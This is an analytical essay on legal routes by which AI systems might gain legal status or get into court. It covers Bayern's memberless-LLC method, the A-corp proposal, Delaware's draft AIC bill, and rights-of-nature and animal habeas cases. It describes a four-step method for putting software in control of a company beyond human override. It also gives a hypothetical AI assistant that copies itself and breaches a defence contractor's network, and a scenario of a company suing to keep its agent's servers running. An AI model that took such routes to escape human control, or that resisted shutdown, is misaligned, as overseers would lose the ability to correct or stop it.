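The companies in these cases already had legal status when they asked for constitutional rights. An AI system might acquire something similar by taking control of a company. Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends an argument he has made since 2014, that existing American law already allows this. He relies on the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are its members, who normally do not have to pay its debts and can run it almost however they like under a private contract, the operating agreement. His method has four steps:

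1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so that the LLC has no members.

The company would then carry out the software's decisions, with no human inside it who could overrule them. The company could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Bayern does not claim that it would have constitutional rights, which he treats as a separate question. The software would not have to be very intelligent. It could be a simple broker for cloud computing, as long as it had some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit can lose by default. The founder could arrange for one in advance.

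Some objections concern consequences. Lynn LoPucki, for example, fears that human survival may depend on rejecting the argument's premises. The legal dispute is mostly about the last step, in which the LLC's last member leaves. Matthew Scherer, who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that the entity is then no longer an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the statute describes situations in which an LLC survives without members. Virginia's statute even allows an LLC to start with no members.

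Bayern seems right about the definitions. But New York's statute and the model law behind many other states' statutes set a default time limit for finding a new member, which suggests that their drafters saw an LLC without members as a temporary problem. Scherer's broader objection, as Bayern understands it, is that courts would find the result too strange to allow. Whether they would depends more on judges' attitudes than on the wording of any statute.

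Bayern also considers an objection he draws from Lauren Scholz's work, that an agreement to do whatever a program decides may be too vague to enforce. He answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary.

He also describes ways to achieve nearly the same result while the LLC still has members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the operating agreement could make it almost impossible for members to interfere. In his most extreme example, an LLC has 1,000 members who barely know one another, any change needs the agreement of 990, and the founder has paid 20 of them to vote no. Four members who supported the project and promised not to interfere would probably be enough. Only one state would have to accept such an arrangement, because American courts generally apply the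 law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

The version with four supporters looks the most likely to survive in court, but it gives the software the least independence because the four could change their minds together. Bayern adds that a founder could lie about having a member, but this shows only that such a company might escape notice. The company would also have good reason to avoid lawsuits, so a creditor or state official will probably bring the first case about a memberless LLC, seeking to dissolve it. The main issue would be company law, though the judge might have to decide whether software alone can run a legal person.

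Other lawyers have looked for a more favourable statute. Several states recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, and in Wyoming such a business can be an LLC. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic's work on whether an AI could be the managing member of such an LLC or own a stake in it. Owning a stake would be partly circular, because the AI would already have to be capable of owning property, which is one of the main abilities the company was supposed to give it.

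An AI system can manage a business without any of these arrangements. An AI agent named Luna has run Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. Quinn reports that Luna makes stock and pricing decisions, hires employees and writes monthly updates for the shop's blog. As Bayern also notes, software can direct a company's activities without legally controlling it. A report that an AI agent has "founded" or "runs" a company is weak evidence of legal independence unless it also identifies the owners and states whether they can dismiss the agent.

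### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, want a new type of company for a different reason. They expect that it will often be hard to tell which AI agent caused a harm. In their example, set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist.

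Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, and it would have to disclose its owners' names. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A secret digital key would prove that an action was the A-corp's, and the AI that held the main key could issue more limited ones to other AIs, such as a key that allowed purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act, so investigators could trace it to the company and its owners without having to settle how many AI agents were involved.

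The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues accept that the people in charge often could not have prevented the harm, so they also want the law to influence the AI systems directly. An AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals. If a lawsuit can take these away, the agent has a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not it is conscious.

Zucca's objection, that an owner could divide a risky business among many poorly funded entities, applies here too. Arbel and colleagues reply that each new A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The strength of this reply depends on how much capital each A-corp must hold. A large telephone company also has a reputation and assets to protect, which the owner of a hundred new A-corps might not have.

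An AI with the main key would have a good deal of practical power, because it could settle the A-corp's lawsuits as it saw fit. But the legal rights would still belong to the A-corp, and their purpose would be to make AI systems easier to govern.

### Delaware's draft bill

In June 2026 a Delaware state committee on AI proposed a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). It would matter far beyond the state because Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, gives the details.

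| Subject | Terms of the draft |
|---|---|
| Management | An AI agent runs the business without routine human supervision |
| Ownership | Each AIC has one member. It dissolves if it has none, and one AIC cannot own another |
| Lawsuits | The AIC can sue and face lawsuits in its own name, but only the member can start and maintain a case for it |
| Capital | The AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State will set, and the member must add money when necessary |
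| Logs | The agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record |
| Liability | The member is not normally liable for the AIC's debts. The exceptions include fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose |
| Trial period | Each test can last up to 24 months, within a programme of 30 months |
| Expiry | The law ends 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it |

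The programme would be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware would decide who could take part, and applicants could not appeal. Only companies and other entities that already exist under Delaware law could apply.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that AI agents will do business regardless of the law, and that a legal identity at least gives an injured party someone to sue. Both writers back the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring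 in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of state revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez expects a new type of entity to add to this.

The ownership rules prevent an AIC from using the two simplest versions of Bayern's method, which are a company with no members and a pair of companies that own each other. The draft also allows legislators to amend or repeal the law at any time, and the changes would apply to existing AICs. States have put clauses like this into company law since *Dartmouth College*, in which Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could reserve the power to change the charters it granted.

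One definition in the draft counts an AI agent as a "person", but only where the word refers to the manager. Other provisions make it easier to hold the AIC responsible by presuming that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its actions. The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the AIC and the member can enforce it. The member can retrain the agent or dissolve the company, and every applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent. An advocate might quote the definition in a later case, but the rest of the draft gives the agent duties without corresponding rights.

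The plan's supporters have described the agent's power to sue more broadly than the draft does. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", and the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits. Under the June text, the agent would have to persuade the member before the AIC could sue. The agent could probably direct the AIC's defence, since it manages the company's affairs and the draft does not reserve that role for the member.

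Critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found it excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By contrast, Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, who also writes on business law, questions whether an AIC would give its owners the protection that the bill's supporters intend. Parts of the draft support her doubt. Members would remain liable under other laws for their own conduct, so an injured customer might sue a member for choosing or training the agent carelessly. A court outside Delaware might also apply its own state's law to an accident in that state. If the shield is weak, businesses will have less reason to form AICs, and lawsuits by AICs will be rarer.

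The plan also has an opponent in Congress, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee. On 26 October 2026 he asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI projects, according to TechSpot. Exclusion laws in other states might also restrict what an AIC could do there.

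Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, when Quinn said it was still a draft. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it creates a tax and fees. If it became law at the end of June 2027, the state would have to start the programme within six months, and the law would expire in mid-2030. AICs could then begin trading in late 2027 or early 2028, and a lawsuit by an AIC before then is very unlikely. Many of the records participants gave the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a court filing might be the first public sign of a dispute.

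### An AIC sues its supplier

Suppose Tidewater AIC sells office furniture online. Its only member is Tidewater Holdings, an LLC owned by Maria Ortiz. The AI agent orders 500 chairs, pays the supplier $60,000 in advance and receives nothing. It records the breach and recommends a lawsuit, but it cannot start one. Tidewater Holdings has to make that decision, which in practice means Ortiz does. Her lawyer files a complaint in the AIC's name in the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that would handle all disputes over sandbox transactions.

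The AIC made the contract, so it owns the right to the chairs or a refund, and it is the party that sues. Tidewater Holdings, as the AIC's member, decides to bring the case and can also drop it. If the AIC wins, it receives the money, and Tidewater can withdraw some of it as long as enough capital remains. Even if the AI agent found the supplier, negotiated the price and gathered all the evidence, it doesn't own the claim, just as an employee who did the same work for an ordinary company wouldn't own that company's claim.

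Ortiz could replace the agent with another company's model halfway through the lawsuit without changing the AIC's claim. She could also wind up the AIC, and anything left after it had paid its debts would go to Tidewater Holdings. The draft gives the agent no way to object to either decision.

This lawsuit would be an ordinary commercial dispute, not a direct or indirect claim. Journalists would probably still write that an AI had sued somebody, and the case might count toward a loosely worded forecasting question.

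The answer would be different if the contract were for the servers that ran the agent. If the servers' owner threatened to cut them off, Tidewater AIC could sue and ask the judge to keep them running until the trial. That would be an indirect claim, because enforcing the company's contract would also protect the agent. Ortiz could still shut the agent down. The agent would have a right of its own only if it, or someone acting for it, could ask a court to stop her.

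## How did rivers and ecosystems get into court?

When companies asked for constitutional rights, judges looked for the people behind the companies. Claims for rivers usually have people behind them too, but several legislatures and courts have made the river itself a legal person and chosen someone to act for it, without deciding whether a river can think or feel. That makes the river cases the most useful precedent for anyone seeking legal status for an AI system without proving that it is conscious. However, AI systems mostly lack the allies and guardians that the rivers had.

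### Stone's guardians

In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (1972) proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. He added in a footnote, which Solum later credited, that readers could apply the analysis to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

Stone set three main conditions for holding rights. The holder must be able to sue, the court must consider harm to the holder itself, and the remedy must benefit the holder. A polluted stream met none of them. In his example, a polluter does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream but only $3,000 to the landowners along it. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000, the polluter can pay the landowners and keep polluting, and the stream gets nothing. Character.AI's speech defence would not meet Stone's conditions either, because it relied only on the rights of the company and its users.

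Stone proposed getting rivers into court by borrowing from the law on adults who can no longer manage their affairs. A friend of an endangered river would ask a court to appoint a guardian, perhaps an environmental group. The guardian could inspect the river, sue in its name and represent it at public hearings. A defeat would bind the river, so a second group could not bring the same case. The guardian would stay on and learn the river's problems, whereas a next friend usually appears for a single lawsuit.

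Stone expected critics to ask how a guardian could know what a river needs, and replied that natural objects can communicate their needs. He took the problem of supervising the guardian more seriously, since there would be no human beneficiary with a selfish reason to do it. He suggested giving that job to the attorney general, who commonly oversees charities.

He also expected ridicule, writing that every proposal to give rights to a new kind of entity is "bound to sound odd or frightening or laughable". In Reason's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the reviewer of the 1974 book version asked readers whether a tree had ever sued them. Ridicule is weak evidence that a claim will fail, and it gives no reason to expect success. Another of Stone's footnotes describes prisoners who sued unsuccessfully after a jailer flushed their tame mouse down the toilet.

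### *Sierra Club v. Morton*

Stone's article discussed a case then before the US Supreme Court. Disney planned a $35 million ski resort for 14,000 visitors a day at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued in June 1969. It relied on its long record of defending such places and did not say that any of its members used the valley. On 19 April 1972, the Court's majority held in *Sierra Club v. Morton* that the Club had no standing. The majority accepted that damage to scenery could count as an injury, but required whoever sued to be among those injured.

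Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that people should be able to sue in the valley's name, since ships and corporations already appear in court as parties. He preferred spokespeople who knew the place, such as hikers and canoeists, to people who had only read about it. A similar rule for AI systems might favour a long-standing user like Seth Brunell over a campaign group that had never used the chatbot.

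The Club did not need Douglas's rule. High Country News reports that the Club amended its complaint to describe harm to its members, and that the resort was stopped. An American group that can find one member who hikes in a threatened forest has little reason to ask a court to recognise the forest. Similarly, a user about to lose an AI companion would usually do better to sue over a contract with the company, which would be an indirect claim.

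### Seven attempts

On 19 September 2006, 34 years after Stone's article, the Pennsylvania borough of Tamaqua passed the first law to treat ecosystems as persons. The borough was fighting plans to dump sewage sludge in an old mining pit. Pagosa Daily Post's *20th Anniversary of 'Rights of Nature'* (2026), a supportive essay, counts more than 60 local governments and tribal nations in the United States, and more than 35 countries, that now recognise such rights "in some way". The Waccamaw, an indigenous people in South Carolina, recognised them on 7 August 2026, according to Intercontinental Cry's *Waccamaw Peoples recognize rights of nature, seek greater say in conservation* (2026). It is hard to tell from these totals how many of the rights a court would enforce. Seven better-known attempts give a clearer picture.

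| Place and route | First demand | Outcome | Who speaks for it | What courts have since enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador: constitution | First suit under it, 23 July 2010 | Constitution, October 2008; first win, 30 March 2011 | Any person or group | A plan to restore a river; the loss of mining permits in a cloud forest |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand: negotiated statute | 1870s | Act, 20 March 2017 | Two people, one nominated by Māori tribes and one by the government | The Act works mainly through officials' decisions |
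| Atrato River, Colombia: court order | Early 2015 | Ruling, 10 November 2016 | The state and local communities, jointly | Clean-up orders, with poor compliance |
| Ganges and Yamuna, India: court order | 2014 | Ruling, 20 March 2017; suspended, 7 July 2017 | Three officials | Nothing under the suspended ruling |
| Mar Menor, Spain: citizens' initiative | Campaign after a fish die-off in 2019 | Law in 2022; upheld, 20 November 2024 | Any individual, alongside official guardians | The lagoon's right to take part in pollution cases |
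| Lake Erie, Ohio: city charter | Campaign after a water crisis in August 2014 | Vote, 26 February 2019; struck down, 27 February 2020 | The city and its residents | Nothing |
| Colorado River: federal lawsuit | 25 September 2017 | Withdrawn, 4 December 2017 | Next friends | Nothing |

The rights that lasted were either granted by the highest authority able to cancel them or survived a challenge before it. Those that did not last included India's, which came from a state court that the Supreme Court could overrule, and Toledo's, which came from a city bound by state and federal law. Seven prominent cases are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that an AI system's first win in a lower court could be short-lived.

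### Ecuador, New Zealand and Spain

Ecuador's constitution lets anyone sue on nature's behalf. Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle did so after a provincial government widened a road and dumped the rock in the Vilcabamba River, which then flooded land downstream. They were landowners with a grievance, but *The Ecuadorian Exemplar* explains that they relied on nature's rights rather than their property rights. Their first petition failed because they had not named the right defendants. The provincial court then ruled for the river and ordered a restoration plan and a public apology in the local newspaper, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such cases. The court also held that the government should have shown beforehand that the work would do no harm. A judge who took that approach to an AI system would expect its developer to show beforehand that retraining would not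 harm it, which would be hard when nobody agrees on what harms an AI system.

Other Ecuadorian plaintiffs waited much longer. Two communities, one Afro-descendant and one indigenous, sued two palm-oil companies in July 2010 and got a decision in January 2017. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador* (2017) notes that the court ruled for them but blamed the state instead of the companies. In 2021, when the constitution was thirteen years old, the country's top court protected the Los Cedros cloud forest and stripped mining companies of their permits, as IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights In Ecuador* describes.

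Smith (2026) warns in *Rights of Nature* that such rights could subject routine development to endless litigation. The warning applies most to countries like Ecuador, where anyone can sue. Stone wanted a single guardian partly to prevent repeated lawsuits.

New Zealand has something close to Stone's guardian. Whanganui iwi, the Māori tribes of the river, had sought recognition of their relationship with it since the 1870s. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled their historical claims and declared the river a legal person. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one guardian and a government minister nominates the other. Both must act in the river's interests, the Auditor-General audits their office, and neither is personally liable for what they do in good faith. The settlement also included $80 million in redress and $30 million for a fund to improve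 the river's health, according to the NZ Herald.

The Act gave the river less power than its status suggests. Officials making certain decisions must "recognise and provide for" that status, but the Act leaves private property rights and rights to the water unchanged unless it expressly says otherwise. Reynecke calls the result an "instrumentally hollow framework" and argues that personhood let the government avoid the Māori claim to power and property.

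A decision about the Waikato, a New Zealand river that is not a legal person, supports part of this criticism. In 2026 the Environment Court ended almost a decade of proceedings over a plan to improve water quality in the Waikato and Waipā rivers. Te Ao Māori News' *River iwi celebrate landmark victory* (2026) reports that the court affirmed the official vision for the Waikato as the guiding framework. Advocates for AI systems might also gain more from a specific rule, such as a duty to keep copies of retired models, than from a declaration of personhood.

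In Spain, the lawyer Teresa Vicente started the campaign after huge numbers of fish died in the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon in Murcia. Citizens proposed the law, and the Senate approved it by 230 votes to 3. Anyone who sues acts in the name of the lagoon's ecosystem, "the true interested party" in the wording that the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) quotes.

Vox, a far-right party, challenged the law, arguing in part that rights for a lagoon offended human dignity. The Constitutional Court answered that these rights reinforce human dignity because people's well-being depends on ecosystems (Gonzalez Merinero, 2025). *La hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* (2025) argues that the court upheld the law only by "watering down" its claim that nature matters for its own sake. The court's reasoning would be little help to an AI system, because people can live without a particular chatbot and protecting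 one might reduce their control over it.

Judges had begun to apply the law before that ruling. On 31 August 2023 a judge in Cartagena summoned the lagoon's representatives in a criminal investigation into mining waste, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Spain criminal court case*. The lagoon first had its own lawyers at a trial in 2026, where an environmental association acted as private prosecutor against a farmer accused of dumping 70,500 cubic metres of nitrate-rich water, according to Andalucia Today's *The Mar Menor makes history with its own representatives in court*. In August 2026 the Provincial Court of Murcia sentenced a farmer to 15 months in prison for polluting the lagoon, as Murcia Today's *San Javier farmer jailed for dumping brine into the Mar Menor* reports.

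The dumping alleged at that first trial took place in 2015 and 2016, years before the lagoon had any rights, so the charges cannot have depended on its personhood. The new law added another party to the case, with its own lawyers. Even this representation depends on a few committed people. Vicente became president of the lagoon's committee of representatives but resigned, along with its secretary, a few months after the committee started work, according to Alicante Today's *Resignations shake newly formed Mar Menor oversight committee*.

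### Colombia and India

Judges made the Atrato, the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons in cases brought for other reasons. The Atrato case was a *tutela*, a petition to protect an individual's or community's fundamental rights. Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities said illegal mining was destroying their water, food and health. In *Judgment T-622/16 (The Atrato River Case)* (2016), the Constitutional Court of Colombia protected the communities' rights and also recognised the river as a holder of rights. *Los derechos de la naturaleza en Colombia* (Ramírez Cleves, 2025) reviews other Colombian rulings that followed.

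The Atrato ruling still stands, but the river remains polluted. The government set up a commission of guardians and included the river in its 2023 development plan. Codechocó, the regional environmental agency, has destroyed illegal miners' machinery and restored 170 hectares, but it has met only 17% of the decontamination requirements. ABColombia's *Rights of the River Atrato in Choco* (2025) reports that armed groups still fight over territory and illegal gold mining still causes severe damage. A court order would probably have more effect on an AI developer, because it has a known address and assets that a court can reach.

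The Indian case began with a resident's complaint that two state governments had failed to help set up a management board for the Ganges. In December 2016 the High Court of Uttarakhand issued orders about mining and encroachment on the riverbank. Officials did not comply, and according to Natural Justice (2020) this led to a second judgment, which declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. The judges relied on cases that treated Hindu idols as persons, the same branch of law as the family idol dispute Solum described. They classed the rivers as minors and named three officials as their guardians, including Uttarakhand's chief secretary and its chief lawyer.

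Uttarakhand appealed, arguing that policy on rivers that cross several states was a matter for the central government. Down To Earth's *SC stays UK HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna living entities* reports that the state also argued that flood victims might sue the guardians. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling less than four months after the High Court made it.

The fear of lawsuits had some basis, because the High Court had given the rivers duties and liabilities as well as rights. New Zealand's Act dealt with this problem by protecting its guardians from personal liability. The High Court also chose the guardians poorly. Two of the three worked for a state government that had not complied with the court's earlier orders, and that government then went to court to end the guardianship. A judge who appointed OpenAI as guardian of its own chatbot would create a similar conflict of interest.

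### American lawsuits and the reaction to them

The Colorado River suit is the closest American parallel to a petition by lawyers on behalf of an AI system. *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (Flores-Williams, 2017) named the river's ecosystem as the plaintiff and the state of Colorado as the defendant. Environmental activists and two of their organisations, including Deep Green Resistance, acted as next friends and asked a federal court to declare the river a person with rights to exist and flourish.

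Within a month, the state asked the court to dismiss the case. Westword's *Attorney to Withdraw Colorado River Lawsuit Under Threat of Sanctions* reports that the state attorney general's office then warned the lawyer, Jason Flores-Williams, that it would seek financial penalties and that he could be disbarred, because it considered the suit unlawful and frivolous. He withdrew the case ten weeks after filing it. The court dismissed it with prejudice, which prevents the same plaintiff from bringing the same claim again, and never ruled on whether a river can be a legal person.

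One of the next friends explained in San Diego Free Press' *Time to Escalate* (2017) that he had expected to lose but joined anyway, because he thought a defeat would prove that American law favours corporations over nature. Some people will probably sue on behalf of an AI system for the same reason, so a poor chance of winning does not rule out an early filing. Penalties like those in Colorado would discourage lawyers more than people like Brunell, who represent themselves and have no law licence to lose.

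In Toledo, Ohio, toxic pollution in Lake Erie made the tap water undrinkable for nearly three days in August 2014. Residents responded with the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which let the city or any resident sue polluters on the lake's behalf. Turnout for the vote on it was 9%, according to *This is Not a Close Call*, by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the measure. The first lawsuit over the lake's rights sought to abolish them. Drewes Farms, a business based 40 miles away, sued the city the morning after the vote, the Toledo Blade (2020) reports.

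Judge Jack Zouhary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck the measure down in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020). He found it too vague for anyone to know what it prohibited. He also held that Toledo had exceeded its powers, because the lake borders four states and two countries. He did not reject the aim, and thought that careful drafting could probably produce a valid law on pollution.

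In July 2019, less than five months after the vote and before Zouhary ruled, Ohio's legislature used the state budget to deny nature and ecosystems standing in the state's trial courts. In 2020, Florida barred local governments from granting rights to nature, and some states now exclude nature, animals and AI systems from legal personhood in the same statute. A weak claim can therefore leave its supporters worse off than if they had never made it, because besides losing one case on standing, they may prompt a statute that blocks all later ones.

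### Who would speak for an AI system?

Most of the rivers had human allies with strong claims of their own. Whanganui iwi had a grievance that the government wanted to settle, and the Atrato communities needed clean water. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its users. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for years may be deeply upset to lose it, but no government owes chatbot users a settlement for historical wrongs. The New Zealand government could also transfer the parts of the riverbed it already owned, whereas an AI system's developer would have to give up control of a commercial product, or a legislature would have to take that control away.

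Defining the entity would also be harder for an AI system. Stone saw that a guardian might have to choose between a stream, the river it feeds and the whole water cycle. New Zealand's Act avoids the problem by treating the river, its tributaries and its bed as one whole from the mountains to the sea. An advocate for an AI system could be speaking for the underlying model, one running copy or a character that appears in certain conversations. A guardian of OpenAI's whole model might reasonably accept an update that erased the entities Brunell wanted to protect.

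A river's guardian can measure pollution and count fish. An AI system can state its wishes in words, but its developer's training shapes those words and a user's prompts can change them. Solum warned that a program demanding its freedom would be easy to write. An AI system's guardian would need other evidence of the system's interests, and there is no agreed test for them.

No one is an obvious choice to be an AI system's guardian. The developer knows the system best but would often be the defendant. A user may know only the version in their own conversations, and a campaign group may want a test case more than it wants the best result for the system. New Zealand's method of having two guardians could reduce these conflicts if, for example, a regulator nominated one and an independent research body the other, but that would require legislation.

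Stone thought a new law might not be necessary, because an advocate could ask a judge to apply an existing guardianship statute to a river. The California statute he had in mind covered "any person" unable to manage their own affairs. He admitted that calling a river a person would take lawyers as bold as those who had won that status for the railroads. Lawyers who used the same statute for an AI system would have to establish that it is a person before a judge could appoint anyone to argue for it.

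## What happened when lawyers asked courts to free animals?

Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has asked judges to free chimpanzees and elephants on the ground that these animals think, feel and direct their own lives. This is harder than making a river a legal person, which did not require proof that the river has a mind. Anyone planning a series of test cases for AI systems will probably study the Project's methods, although they have not yet worked. Penington, in *Cheyenne Mountain Zoo's elephants are not 'legal persons' under the law*, counted nine lawsuits and no wins by January 2025. Courts in Michigan, Hawaii and Pennsylvania have ruled against the Project since then.

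### Steven Wise's plan

Steven Wise, the lawyer who founded the Project, wanted judges to change the law without waiting for legislators. Habeas corpus comes from the common law, which judges develop case by case. Wise argued that habeas corpus protects the liberty of autonomous beings and that chimpanzees are autonomous, so judges could extend it to them, as earlier judges had used it to free enslaved people.

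Chimpanzees suited this argument because scientists had studied them for decades. *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (Jaffe, 2015) summarises the sworn statements that the Project collected from primatologists and other experts. Chimpanzees share almost 99% of their DNA with humans, recognise themselves in mirrors, play imaginary games and become depressed when a companion dies. An AI campaign would have more trouble finding similar testimony, because researchers disagree about whether any AI system has experiences.

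The Project chose New York after learning that three of the seven chimpanzees it knew of in the state had recently died. New York also lets people name a pet as the beneficiary of a trust, which the Project took as a sign that the state already treated some animals as legal persons.

New York's habeas statute accepts a petition from anyone acting on a detained person's behalf, and the Project argued that a judge could order a hearing before deciding whether a chimpanzee was a person. It kept the dispute narrow by contesting only whether the owners could detain a chimpanzee at all. It did not accuse them of cruelty or of breaking any law, and it did not ask for better cages. Thaler's lawyers narrowed their case in much the same way when they disclaimed any human authorship of his picture. The drawback for an animal is that a complaint about a dirty cage is more likely to succeed than a claim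 to liberty.

### The first petitions

In December 2013 the Project filed three nearly identical petitions for four chimpanzees. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko lived in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Hercules and Leo were at Stony Brook University on Long Island, where researchers studied how chimpanzees move.

The three petitions made the same argument but failed for different reasons, and only Tommy's led to a reasoned appellate ruling on personhood. In his case, an appeals court in Albany held that chimpanzees cannot be persons because they cannot bear legal duties. A court in Rochester rejected Kiko's petition because the Project wanted to move him to another facility, not release him, and it did not decide whether he was a person. The Long Island judge refused the third petition without hearing either side, and an appeals court dismissed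 the appeal because the Project had no automatic right to appeal.

The Project tried again to free Hercules and Leo in a Manhattan court in 2015. Justice Barbara Jaffe thought the earlier judges had not heard from both sides, so she ordered the university to justify detaining the chimpanzees. Some journalists reported that she had recognized them as persons, and a day later Jaffe struck the words "writ of habeas corpus" from the order. Anyone who resolved a forecasting question based on the first news reports would have resolved it wrongly.

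At the hearing on 27 May, the state attorney general's office, representing the university, argued that the Project needed a substantial relationship with the chimpanzees. Jaffe rejected this argument but ruled in July that the Albany decision about Tommy bound her. Famous Trials' *Transcript* quotes her remark that efforts to give chimpanzees rights were "understandable" and might one day succeed. Hercules and Leo moved to a sanctuary in Georgia in 2018, although no court had ordered it.

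New petitions for Tommy and Kiko lost on appeal in 2017, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear them in 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that result but wrote separately that the court could not ignore the issue forever and that a chimpanzee was plainly not just a thing. His opinion set no precedent, but it gave the Project a senior judge's words to quote in later cases.

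### Happy the elephant

The Project filed its first petition for elephants in Connecticut in November 2017. In October 2018 it petitioned for Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. This time the Court of Appeals agreed to hear the case, and on 14 June 2022 it ruled against her by five votes to two.

According to Russell and Mann's *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (2022), the majority held that habeas corpus protects only the liberty of human beings, however intelligent an animal may be. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore also warned of the consequences for farming, property and medical research, as had groups with a stake in those areas. The New York Court of Appeals' *Nonhuman Rights v. Breheny* (2022) lists briefs from zoos, vets, the New York Farm Bureau and the National Association for Biomedical Research. Philosophers and law professors were among those who filed briefs for the other side.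 An AI petition would threaten different businesses, including every company whose products run on the same model.

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, argued that the majority should have asked whether Happy's confinement was unjust enough for a court to end it. He said judges had often used habeas corpus to help people who had few rights under the law of the day, including enslaved people, wives and children, without first requiring proof that they held the rights of a free man. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, relied more on Happy's autonomy. She argued that an autonomous animal has an interest in liberty and that keeping Happy on display for human beings violated it.

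The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". A Michigan court later gave a better response, reasoning that slavery was an atrocity because the law treated persons as property, so ending it did not extend personhood beyond humans. That weakens the analogy as a precedent but leaves unaddressed Wilson's point that judges once used the writ before the rest of the law had caught up.

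The vote might have been closer a few months earlier. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, Fahey (2026) says he voted to hear Happy's case but reached the retirement age of 70 before the argument. His successor, Shirley Troutman, joined the majority. Wilson has since become New York's chief judge, so an AI petition that reached the court during his term would come before at least one judge who does not think habeas corpus is only for humans.

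### Losses in other states

On 21 January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court voted 6–0 to reject a habeas petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the case "boils down to whether an elephant is a person", according to ABA Journal's *Elephants don't have standing to sue to leave the zoo*. State law generally defines "person" to include companies and any "other legal entity", but the court read the habeas statute as covering only human beings. It also refused to treat autonomy as a test, explaining that the protection comes from "the status of being a person", as quoted in Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren't Persons*. On that reasoning, evidence of an AI system's capabilities would be irrelevant.

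Duane Morris, a law firm critical of the campaign, expects judges to eventually call these petitions frivolous. The threat of penalties ended the Colorado River suit within weeks, but the Project has carried on. Its director, Christopher Berry, told the ABA Journal that early losses were to be expected and that every state has its own body of law. This view gives the Project a reason to file in another state after each defeat.

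In Michigan, the Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned to free seven chimpanzees from a roadside zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the common law treats animals as property and that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point". The court said only the state's Supreme Court could make such a change. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 17 July 2026, and Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented.

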